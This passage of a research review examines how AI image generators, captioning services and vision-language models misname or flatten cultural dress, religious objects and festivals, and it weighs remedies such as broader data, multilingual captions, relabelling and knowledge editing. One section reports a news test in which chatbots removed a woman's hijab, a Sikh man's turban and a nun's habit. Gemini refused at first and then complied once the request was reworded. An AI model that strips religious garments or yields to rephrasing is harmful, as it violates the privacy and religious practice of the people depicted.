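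The generators also repeated tropes. In their pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long tunic with loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps, although many Pakistani men wear Western clothes. A researcher who counted only prayer caps would have concluded that the generators handled religious dress well.

Within India, participants found that the generators depicted the majority's culture better than regional celebrations. The generators did not depict Rajwadi Holi, a regional celebration of the spring festival, at all. A participant who is Dalit, from the groups at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, said that a prompt for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali produced an upper-caste celebration. A benchmark with one question about Holi and one about Diwali would probably miss both problems.

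The study's findings depended on who took part. The Dalit participant described tropes that others did not mention, and the Indian groups had less to say about pictures of other countries looking Indian. All the participants spoke English, and Qadri and colleagues think they may have been largely urban and upper class, so other groups might have named different items. The researchers also chose which pictures to show and did not try to measure failure rates.

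Clothing was still a common complaint in *Back to the Communities* (2025), in which eight groups judged AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. A participant from Kazakhstan said the pictures mixed in features from other Central Asian countries. However, pictures could be inaccurate without being demeaning, and Nigerian participants saw demeaning connotations in only 3% of theirs.

### From drawing to recognition

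A recognition system may correctly identify an item that an image generator gets wrong, because it starts with a picture instead of having to produce one from words. If a generator's text encoder has no useful embedding for "Rajwadi", it will draw the celebration incorrectly even if its training data included many photographs of it under another name. A recognition system might label one of those photographs "Holi", which is correct but less specific.

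Success at generating images doesn't reliably carry over to recognition either. A generator needs to draw only one typical menorah, but a recognition system also has to identify unusual ones. If a generator draws a church for "house of worship", that shows which building it treats as typical, but not whether a similar model would recognise a mosque. The South Asian study is more useful as a source of test items. Researchers could collect photographs of Rajwadi Holi and Dalit Diwali celebrations and ask current models to describe them.

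### Hijabs, skin tone and gender

Developers often check the variety of people in a dataset by skin tone and perceived gender. *Generalized People Diversity* (Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) looked at which differences people notice. Annotators saw three photographs at a time and chose the person who was the most different. Each set received one vote each from Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines.

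In 12 of the sets, one person wore a hijab and the other two wore Western clothes. Annotators in all four regions consistently chose the person in the hijab. They may simply have picked the odd one out, so the researchers made two more sets in which either the hijab or skin tone could make someone the odd one out. Each set had a woman in a hijab, a bareheaded woman with the same skin tone, and a bareheaded woman with a different skin tone. The woman in the hijab received three of the four votes in one set and all four in the other.

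A separate test used 100 sets in which one person differed in skin tone and another in perceived gender. Annotators chose the person whose perceived gender differed in 81 sets and the person whose skin tone differed in 11. The researchers did not report a direct comparison between a hijab and a difference in gender.

The hijab result is tentative because it comes from a pool of only eight annotators and the direct comparison with skin tone used just two sets. A large sun hat might have attracted as many votes. The study also measured what people notice rather than what a system recognises.

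Still, it suggests that people might find a dataset balanced only by skin tone and gender, with no hijabs or turbans, much less varied than the figures indicate.

Search results can have the same problem. Srinivasan and colleagues compared several ways of making them more varied. In both follow-up sets, a method that used only skin tone and perceived gender favoured the woman with the different skin tone, while a method trained partly on annotators' judgements favoured the woman in the hijab. For the query "bride", that method also moved up a bride in traditional Chinese dress and a bride in a wheelchair, whereas the simpler method tended to bring up pictures with more men.

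### What blind users notice

Automatic image descriptions now appear on Facebook and LinkedIn and in Microsoft Office, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025). For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), researchers interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used apps that describe images or read text aloud.

One participant, a native Khmer speaker, had a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a crowned dancer in Cambodian tradition. Microsoft's Seeing AI app described the dancer as an animal. Another participant tried to read a Quran with Arabic and English side by side. The app did not support Arabic, and the Arabic text seemed to stop it from reading the English as well. A benchmark would probably not include either item.

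The owner of the T-shirt caught the mistake because they knew they had no shirt with an animal on it. They might have believed a more plausible description, such as "a woman in a costume". Other participants checked descriptions by touch, with a second app or by asking a sighted person, and many avoided tasks they could not check. Their reports therefore probably include more absurd mistakes than plausible ones.

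Researchers can find such vague descriptions by checking captions themselves. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* describes a check of 100 captions from the two models that scored highest on blind and low-vision people's photographs with cultural content. About a third of the captions (31% for Qwen2-VL and 33% for Idefics3) were accurate but generic, leaving out details such as the names of symbols and cultural figures. One caption for a South Korean 500-won coin mentioned "a bird in flight" without naming it as a red-crowned crane or giving the coin's country or value.

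A developer who relied on the automatic scores would have missed this problem. The scores come from a CLIP-based measure that compares a caption with the picture and with human captions. Qwen2-VL scored 75.9 on ordinary photographs and 76.9 on the cultural ones.

### Captions for news and archive photographs

For *Understanding and evaluating harms of AI-generated image captions in political images* (2023), Sarhan and Hegelich collected 1,000 pictures from the politics sections of news outlets and captioned them with the December 2021 version of Microsoft's Azure service. An earlier version was among the services that did worse in 2019 on photographs from poorer homes. Some of the results are below.

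| Photograph | Caption from Azure |
|---|---|
| Afghan women in burqas, which cover the whole body and face | People wearing blue and yellow raincoats |
| Muslim women praying in Jakarta | A group of women in white dresses |
| An Indigenous leader from the Amazon in a traditional headpiece | A man wearing a hat |
| Hindus performing rituals in a foam-covered river at the festival of Chhath Puja | A person and a child in the snow |
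| Spectators at a camel race in Niger | A group of people in traditional dress |
| A man carrying a child near a hut in the Central African Republic | A man carrying a child, with Uganda's Kasubi Tombs in the background |

"Raincoats" is wrong, while "hat" is correct but too general. The Kasubi Tombs caption is too specific, because it gives an ordinary hut the name of a famous royal burial site. Azure also described temples of the Yazidis, a persecuted religious minority, as caves. It correctly mentioned turbans and headscarves in other pictures.

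Sarhan and Hegelich chose their examples for their political significance and do not give an error rate, so the raincoat caption does not show how often the service mislabels burqas. The service is also several years old, so the examples are poor evidence about current products.

Outsiders also cannot always tell whether a system failed to recognise something or was restricted from mentioning it. Azure described protests in many countries as people holding signs or flags, although software that could read signs and identify flags already existed. Sarhan and Hegelich conclude that this vagueness was a choice. Similarly, Azure's model may have failed to recognise that the women in Jakarta were praying, or Microsoft may have limited what its captions could mention about religion.

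In *‘We can see a savage’* (2025), Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues used the captioning function of the image generator Midjourney on 100 archive photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions at which Western organisers put colonised people on display. They generated 20 captions for each photograph in July 2024 and judged that 54.5% of the captions contained cultural erasure. Some captions called traditional clothing "rags", and others described lip plates as "African masks".

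That figure includes captions that named the wrong people or presented a scene of coercion as a festival, so it does not measure errors about dress alone. The researchers chose pictures that were common online because Midjourney's training data was more likely to have included them. The organisers had staged many of the scenes to make the people look primitive, so the results may not apply to someone's wedding photographs.

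### Complaints about chatbots and generated pictures

Several complaints from 2025 and 2026 concern edited or generated pictures. On 1 October 2026, the Guardian published a test in which a reporter asked chatbots to remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), a blog post about the test, reports that ChatGPT and Grok did so. Google's Gemini refused at first but uncovered her hair when the reporter asked for a more "western" look. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) also reports that the chatbots refused some requests to remove a dress.

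The chatbots evidently located the head coverings, since they removed them. But the reporter's requests had already mentioned the garments, so the test doesn't show that the chatbots would have named them unprompted. The test mainly concerned the meaning of the garment. Grok's reply treated removing the hijab as a simple change of clothes or hair, but for many women who wear one, uncovering their hair violates their privacy or religious practice. One reporter ran the test on a few pictures, and the chatbots' answers changed with the wording of the requests.

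Indigenous people have objected to inaccurate pictures of themselves. In March 2026 the Cree artist Donita Large criticised an AI-generated image in a news story, partly because a woman in the background wore a beaded headpiece that resembled a headdress. Large called it inauthentic and compared it to Hollywood's images of Indigenous people, according to National Indigenous Times' *Cree artist Donita Large condemns use of AI image in news story*. *How AI images are ‘flattening’ Indigenous cultures* (McMullan and Stasiuk, 2025) describes criticism of Adobe for hosting AI-generated stock images labelled "Indigenous Australians" that did not resemble Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

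These are failures of generation, but they could affect recognition later. Developers collect image-text pairs from the web, which can include stock images like these with confident labels. If enough invented regalia enters the training data under the name of a real people, a model could learn to associate the name with the invention. Coverage measured by counting captions would then appear to improve, even though the data had no more pictures of the real regalia.

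### What developers disclose

ALIGN's developers at Google wrote in 2021 that sensitive religious and cultural items needed more testing and training because they might be mislabeled in some of the web data. They also called for checks that the mix of people, clothing, food and art in the data did not skew the model's performance. They said this work would be necessary before such a model was used in a product.

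Google researchers have since studied related questions. Qadri's team, all of whom worked at Google, studied image generators, and Srinivasan's team, most of whom worked there, studied how to vary search results. The 2025 results for Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's DINOv3 came from Dollar Street, which has no category for religious objects. A buyer can't learn from any of this work how often a model would misname a menorah or a turban.

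Developers could report results for each garment or object in a system card, a company's description of a model's tests and risks. The card could give the number of test photographs, the model's accuracy and its most common wrong answer. An entry such as "Burqa, 200 photographs, 85% correct, most often mistaken for a raincoat" would be more informative than an average over all clothing.

A company would also need to publish its rules about which words its products may use. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) examines the dilemmas companies face when they use software to describe people to blind users, with Facebook's automatic alt text as its main case. If a company blocks the word "hijab" to avoid labelling people by religion, better training data will not change the description a blind user hears.

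## Whether more or better data closes the gap

If systems misname things because they have seen too few examples, more examples should help. Researchers have tried commissioned photographs, looser filters, different labels and repairs to trained models. The most useful experiments vary the data while keeping the model and the amount of training fixed, and test on pictures from a different source. Nearly all of them measure success on household goods or landmarks, so they are only indirectly relevant to dress and religious objects.

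### Training on photographs from more homes

In 2023 Harvard's engineering school announced that a network trained on Dollar Street correctly identified objects "65% more frequently" than commonly used networks. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. The researchers matched 96 of the collection's topics to ImageNet categories, which left 21,536 pictures, and used 60% of these to fine-tune, or further train, an existing network. They put all of a family's pictures into either training or testing, so no home in the test had appeared in training.

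The fine-tuned network's top-5 accuracy averaged 75% and was about the same at every income level. The table compares that figure with the average for seven ordinary networks.

| Monthly income | Ordinary networks | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27–200 | 18.0% | 57 | 317% |
| $200–684 | 34.1% | 41 | 120% |
| $685–1,997 | 44.7% | 30 | 68% |
| $1,998–19,671 | 57.4% | 18 | 31% |

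None of these figures is 65%. The paper gives that number as a maximum ("as much as 65%"), but the announcement presented it as a general result. The 65% may be the gain in percentage points over the weakest network in the poorest homes, which would have had to score about 10%. MLCommons, the consortium that publishes the dataset, reported a 50% improvement for lower-income households, and IEEE Spectrum wrote that the network became more than 50 percent more accurate. Those figures also look like percentage points, since the average gain in the poorer half of the table is 49 points.

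The income gap almost disappeared, but the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and shared its labelling conventions. If a family cleans its teeth with bare fingers, Dollar Street can label a photograph of a hand "toothbrush". A network can learn that convention and score higher without getting better at recognising toothbrushes. The paper also doesn't report how well the network still did on ImageNet, or compare it with a network fine-tuned only on pictures from rich homes.

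Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a better controlled test with GeoDE. They kept the training set at 38,353 pictures, replaced 29,820 of its ImageNet pictures with GeoDE pictures of the same classes, and retrained only the last layer of the network. Accuracy on GeoDE's test pictures rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 points to 3.3.

They then tested both versions on Dollar Street, which neither had trained on. Average accuracy across 13 shared classes rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures and from 19% to 36% for cleaning equipment, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins and from 89% to 85% for stoves. The average gain was smaller than on GeoDE, which suggests that part of the improvement on GeoDE came from learning how its photographs tend to look.

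In another of their tests, a network trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures did as well on the rest of Dollar Street as one trained on 3,000 GeoDE pictures, so each Dollar Street picture was as useful as about twelve from GeoDE. For menorahs, a few hundred photographs taken in people's homes might therefore help more than thousands from shops' websites.

The only result about religion is for "religious building", a class that covers every faith. It was among the classes that improved most when the researchers added pictures from East Asia.

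### Keeping captions in other languages

Commissioned collections are small, while the web has billions of pictures that developers discard because the captions are not in English. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of discarding them by training SigLIP models on three versions of a Google web collection: images with English captions only, images with captions in all languages, and the same multilingual set with every caption translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion image-caption pairs, and they trained three models per version to see how much results varied by chance.

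| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right COCO caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

Accuracy improved most on the landmarks, which include places of worship. An English-only model mistook São Paulo's cathedral for the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal, while a model trained on all languages identified it correctly. With translated captions, the gap between the richest and poorest homes on Dollar Street shrank from 32.5 points to 27.4. Speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish supplied the concepts in the fourth row and chose the pictures. Accuracy rose for Indonesian, Mandarin and Turkish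 but hardly changed for Swahili and Tamil.

Scores on the standard tests fell, which helps explain why developers kept the English filter. Pouget and colleagues looked for a compromise by first training on translated global data and finishing with a short period of English only. ImageNet accuracy recovered to 70.3%, but only about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks remained. Mixing the two kinds of data equally from the start kept about 4.5 of those points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. A developer who cares about both landmarks and ImageNet would probably choose the mixture, although it means training a new model from scratch.

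Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, found no such drawback. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs from the web, translated every caption into English, and kept the pairs whose image and caption matched well. They trained a CLIP model on each resulting dataset. The GeoDE column gives each model's accuracy on its worst region.

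| Training data | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, English captions only | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Filtered, original captions in any language | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| Same pictures, captions then translated | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| Captions translated first, then filtered | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Both filtered sets together | 33.6% | 72.5% |

Translating the captions alone made the model worse, probably because machine translation garbles the fragments people write as captions. The benefit came from filtering the data again after translation, which replaced about a third of the pictures. Before translation, English captions were a third of the raw collection but dominated what the filter kept, because it scored them higher. After translation, most of the captions it kept were originally in other languages. In a comparison that kept the top 30% of pairs each time, accuracy rose in all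 six GeoDE regions, with the largest gain, 5.5 points, in Africa.

The two studies may disagree about ImageNet because their collections differ in size. Nguyen and colleagues' filter kept only 16 million pairs when limited to English captions, so good foreign pictures filled a shortage. Pouget and colleagues trained their models on 10 billion pairs, which may already have included enough English material. Model size could also matter. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that worldwide data reduced a Meta model's accuracy in English until the researchers used a large enough network, and Pouget and colleagues' networks were much smaller than that.

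### A hundred billion pictures

Developers could also keep collecting data in the hope that it will include more rare things. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 10 billion and 100 billion barely filtered image-text pairs from the web. With the larger dataset, the largest model's accuracy on Dollar Street objects rose from 51.4% to 52.6%, and its gap between income groups narrowed from 33.0 to 32.1 points. For a smaller model, the gap grew slightly.

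Accuracy at guessing which country a Dollar Street photograph came from improved much more, from 40.9% to 46.3%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that scale helps with cultural diversity. The result is weak evidence that scale helps models name objects, since a model can learn that a kitchen looks Indian without learning what anything in it is called.

These small gains are consistent with the finding that accuracy rises with the logarithm of concept frequency. Every model in the comparison processed 100 billion pairs, so the models trained on the smaller collection went through it ten times. A given object appeared about equally often in both cases, but the larger collection showed it in more varied pictures, so the experiment tests the effect of variety more than quantity.

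In another experiment, they compared 5 billion English pairs that CLIP had selected with 5 billion chosen at random. Training on CLIP's selection gave better results on standard tests but worse results on geographically diverse ones. This fits the concern that such filters discard correct captions for unfamiliar things.

In the other experiment, they raised the share of seven rarely used languages to 1% each, from levels such as 0.24% for Hebrew and 0.04% for Telugu. Models became better at matching pictures with captions in these seven languages and slightly worse in the others. This might be an easy way to help with some identity-linked items, because Hebrew captions are more likely than English ones to mention a hanukkiah, but the experiment did not measure accuracy on individual objects.

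### Naming things by what they are for

Nwatu and colleagues changed the labels instead of the pictures. In Dollar Street, a Nepali charpai (a bed frame strung with rope or webbing) and a Malawian straw mat are both labelled "bed", and CLIP often fails to match such pictures to that word. For the Culture Affordance Atlas, GPT-4o described the purpose of each topic, such as "object that provides a place to sleep". Other models captioned each photograph and picked out the name of the object that served that purpose. The researchers rewrote 1,458 of those names by hand. Twenty-one people from seven countries judged that the descriptions fitted 90% of a sample of pictures.

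They then searched Dollar Street twice with both CLIP and SigLIP 2, once using each topic's name and once using its purpose. They did not retrain either model, so the experiment tests the wording of the search, not the value of new training data. Searching by purpose cut the difference in recall between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2.

But overall recall fell even as the gap narrowed, so recall must have dropped for richer homes, and at least part of the improvement in equality came from doing worse on their pictures. Some errors occurred because CLIP tended to match the nouns in a prompt, so a prompt for an object that cleans dishes returned crockery and cutlery. Prompts that combined the name and the purpose ("A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils") worked better, raising recall for poorer homes, reducing it slightly for richer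 ones, and nearly removing the link between income and how well CLIP matched the picture to the text.

Grouping objects by purpose can hide the name that matters for identity. A system that calls a charpai "something to sleep on" is correct, and more helpful than one that calls it a fence, but it still has not named the charpai. The loss is greater for a menorah. Labeling it by its obvious purpose, as an "object that provides light", groups it with torches and desk lamps and omits its connection to Hanukkah. None of the atlas's seven categories, which include cooking, hygiene and travel, covers worship or ceremony.

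The atlas records specific names as well as purposes, in 367 entries that each cite published evidence, mostly from ethnographers. Nwatu and colleagues took its 100 rarest objects, such as the calabash, and looked for them in the label lists of seven datasets. Open Images had 61 of them, ImageNet had 8 and GeoDE had none, while 34 were on none of the seven lists. A developer could search by purpose to find pictures that a search by name would miss, and then ask people who use the object what it is called. Having a captioning model name the object instead is risky, because a model that has never learned "charpai" will write "bed".

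### Fine-tuning on thousands of cultural items

Developers can also teach new items to a trained model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several open vision-language models on the training part of CultureVerse, which covers 19,682 items with up to four pictures each, and called the resulting models CultureVLM. They report that accuracy on cultural questions rose, gaps between regions and between kinds of item narrowed, and general abilities did not decline significantly, with larger training sets helping more.

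This experiment suits the question better than the household studies do, because its items include festivals and other traditions, and the model has to name them. But every item in the test also appeared in training, with different pictures. GPT-4o wrote both sets of questions, so a model could improve partly by learning how GPT-4o phrases a right answer. Liu and colleagues respond that the gains carried over to other datasets, and to continents and kinds of item left out of the training. If that holds up, a developer could make some progress on all items without having examples of each one.

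### Unknown, or known but not recognised

A model may fail to name a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument with a flared bell, in a photograph because it has never learned what one is, or because it has learned about the instrument from text but cannot recognise it by sight. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* separates these cases with 1,090 items and 3,216 pictures. The researchers first gave a model only the item's name, asked for a short definition, and counted the item as known if the definition was right. They then showed the model a picture of the item, with no written name visible, and asked what it was.

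| Model | Defined correctly from the name | Recognised in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 60.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 44.6% |

If the two scores are comparable, GPT-5.2 could define but not recognise at least 46% of the items, which would be more than four-fifths of its failures. Models were 12 to 26 points better at recognising items they could define, but the correlation between the two skills was weak. Making models bigger improved definition far more than recognition. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3-VL, the definition score rose by 21 points and the recognition score by less than 2.

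The definition test is somewhat generous, because some names hint at their meaning and a rough definition is easier to produce than an exact name. Even so, the difference affects the choice of remedy. A model that does not know an item needs facts as well as pictures, but one that knows the item and fails to recognise it needs correctly named photographs, not more encyclopaedia articles. The result also narrows the claim about scarcity. Training data can include many texts about an item but few captioned pictures of it, though the researchers did not count either.

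### Editing single items and looking things up

The same researchers tried to repair the failures with knowledge editing, which changes a small part of a trained model to correct one answer. They corrected the model on one misnamed picture at a time. After each correction, they checked whether the model recognised another picture of the same item, whether it still answered questions about unrelated pictures as before, and whether it could use the correction to answer a further question about the item. For the nadaswaram, they showed the picture and asked in which region people play the instrument at weddings. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL 8B.

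| Method | Corrected picture | New picture of the item | Unrelated pictures unaffected | Background question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the last language layer | 100% | 70% | 84% | 16% |
| MEND: a second network predicts the change | 93% | 86% | 81% | 14% |
| WISE: edits go into a separate memory | 100% | 96% | 57% | 14% |
| GRACE: edits apply only to near-identical inputs | 100% | 6% | 99% | 17% |
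| IKE: examples go into the prompt | 97% | 96% | 30% | 23% |

Almost any editing method can correct a model's answer for one picture. The methods that extended the correction to new pictures tended to change other answers more, and none did well on the question about background knowledge. An edited model can label a picture "nadaswaram" without connecting it to what the model learned about the instrument from text.

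Editing also fails as corrections accumulate. The researchers applied up to 250 in a row, and performance had already dropped sharply by the fiftieth. When the smaller Qwen3-VL model was edited by retraining its last layer, it ended up getting 54% of the most recent quarter of the 250 corrections right and 19% of the earliest quarter. A developer could use editing to correct an embarrassing mistake, such as calling a burqa a raincoat, but not to add a few hundred garments.

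Retrieval adds reference material to the prompt without changing the model. The system searches a library of pictures or texts for the closest matches to the user's photograph. IKE works in roughly this way, and its row shows that the model nearly always recognised the new picture, but that the added examples spoiled most of its answers about unrelated pictures. A working product would need to add reference material only when it found a good match.

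The kind of reference material also matters. A system that has not identified the menorah in a photograph will struggle to find a text about menorahs, and the text adds little if the model can already define one. Reference pictures address the weaker skill, recognizing the object by sight, and the large gains from five example pictures of assistive objects suggest that a small library might be enough. Adding an item would then require only a few photographs, which a community could correct or withdraw without anyone retraining the model.

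### Consent, payment and who makes the list

All these remedies except rewording need pictures of people's belongings and customs, which those people may not want to supply. The families in Dollar Street signed consent forms saying that people in many countries would see their information. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that some families may not have had machine learning in mind. The researchers left out pictures whose consent predated newer privacy laws, and anyone can ask for pictures of their home to be removed. This is a reasonable safeguard for the dataset, but it does not affect models already trained on the pictures.

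The photographed families received no payment, only small gifts such as a family portrait. The stated reason was to keep participation voluntary and to stop photographers from paying for access to homes. But the licence lets companies profit from photographs of households that live on $27 a month. GeoDE's organisers paid the people who took its pictures and bought the copyright from them. At their price of $1.08 a picture, 100 photographs each of 1,000 items would cost $108,000, which is little for a large developer. Photographs of ceremonial objects would cost more, since fewer people own these objects and some are brought out only once a year.

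Adding data also requires choosing which items to include. CultureVerse and the editing study both drew on Wikipedia and related sources, and the editing study had 199 items from Eastern Asia but only 24 from Western Africa. Members of a group would probably choose better, but some may want a sacred object left out altogether, in which case its absence is not a fault. Others may object to photographs of their dress because of the risk of surveillance.

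No list of cultural items will ever be complete. CultureVerse's 19,682 items come to about 105 per country, far too few for India or Nigeria, and customs change. Keeping more of the web's captions partly avoids the problem by including items that nobody thought to list, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular item will be covered. Developers can also collect data for a specific use. The makers of an app for blind people, for example, could ask their users what they own, wear and celebrate, collect a handful of pictures of each thing, and add more whenever someone reports a mistake.
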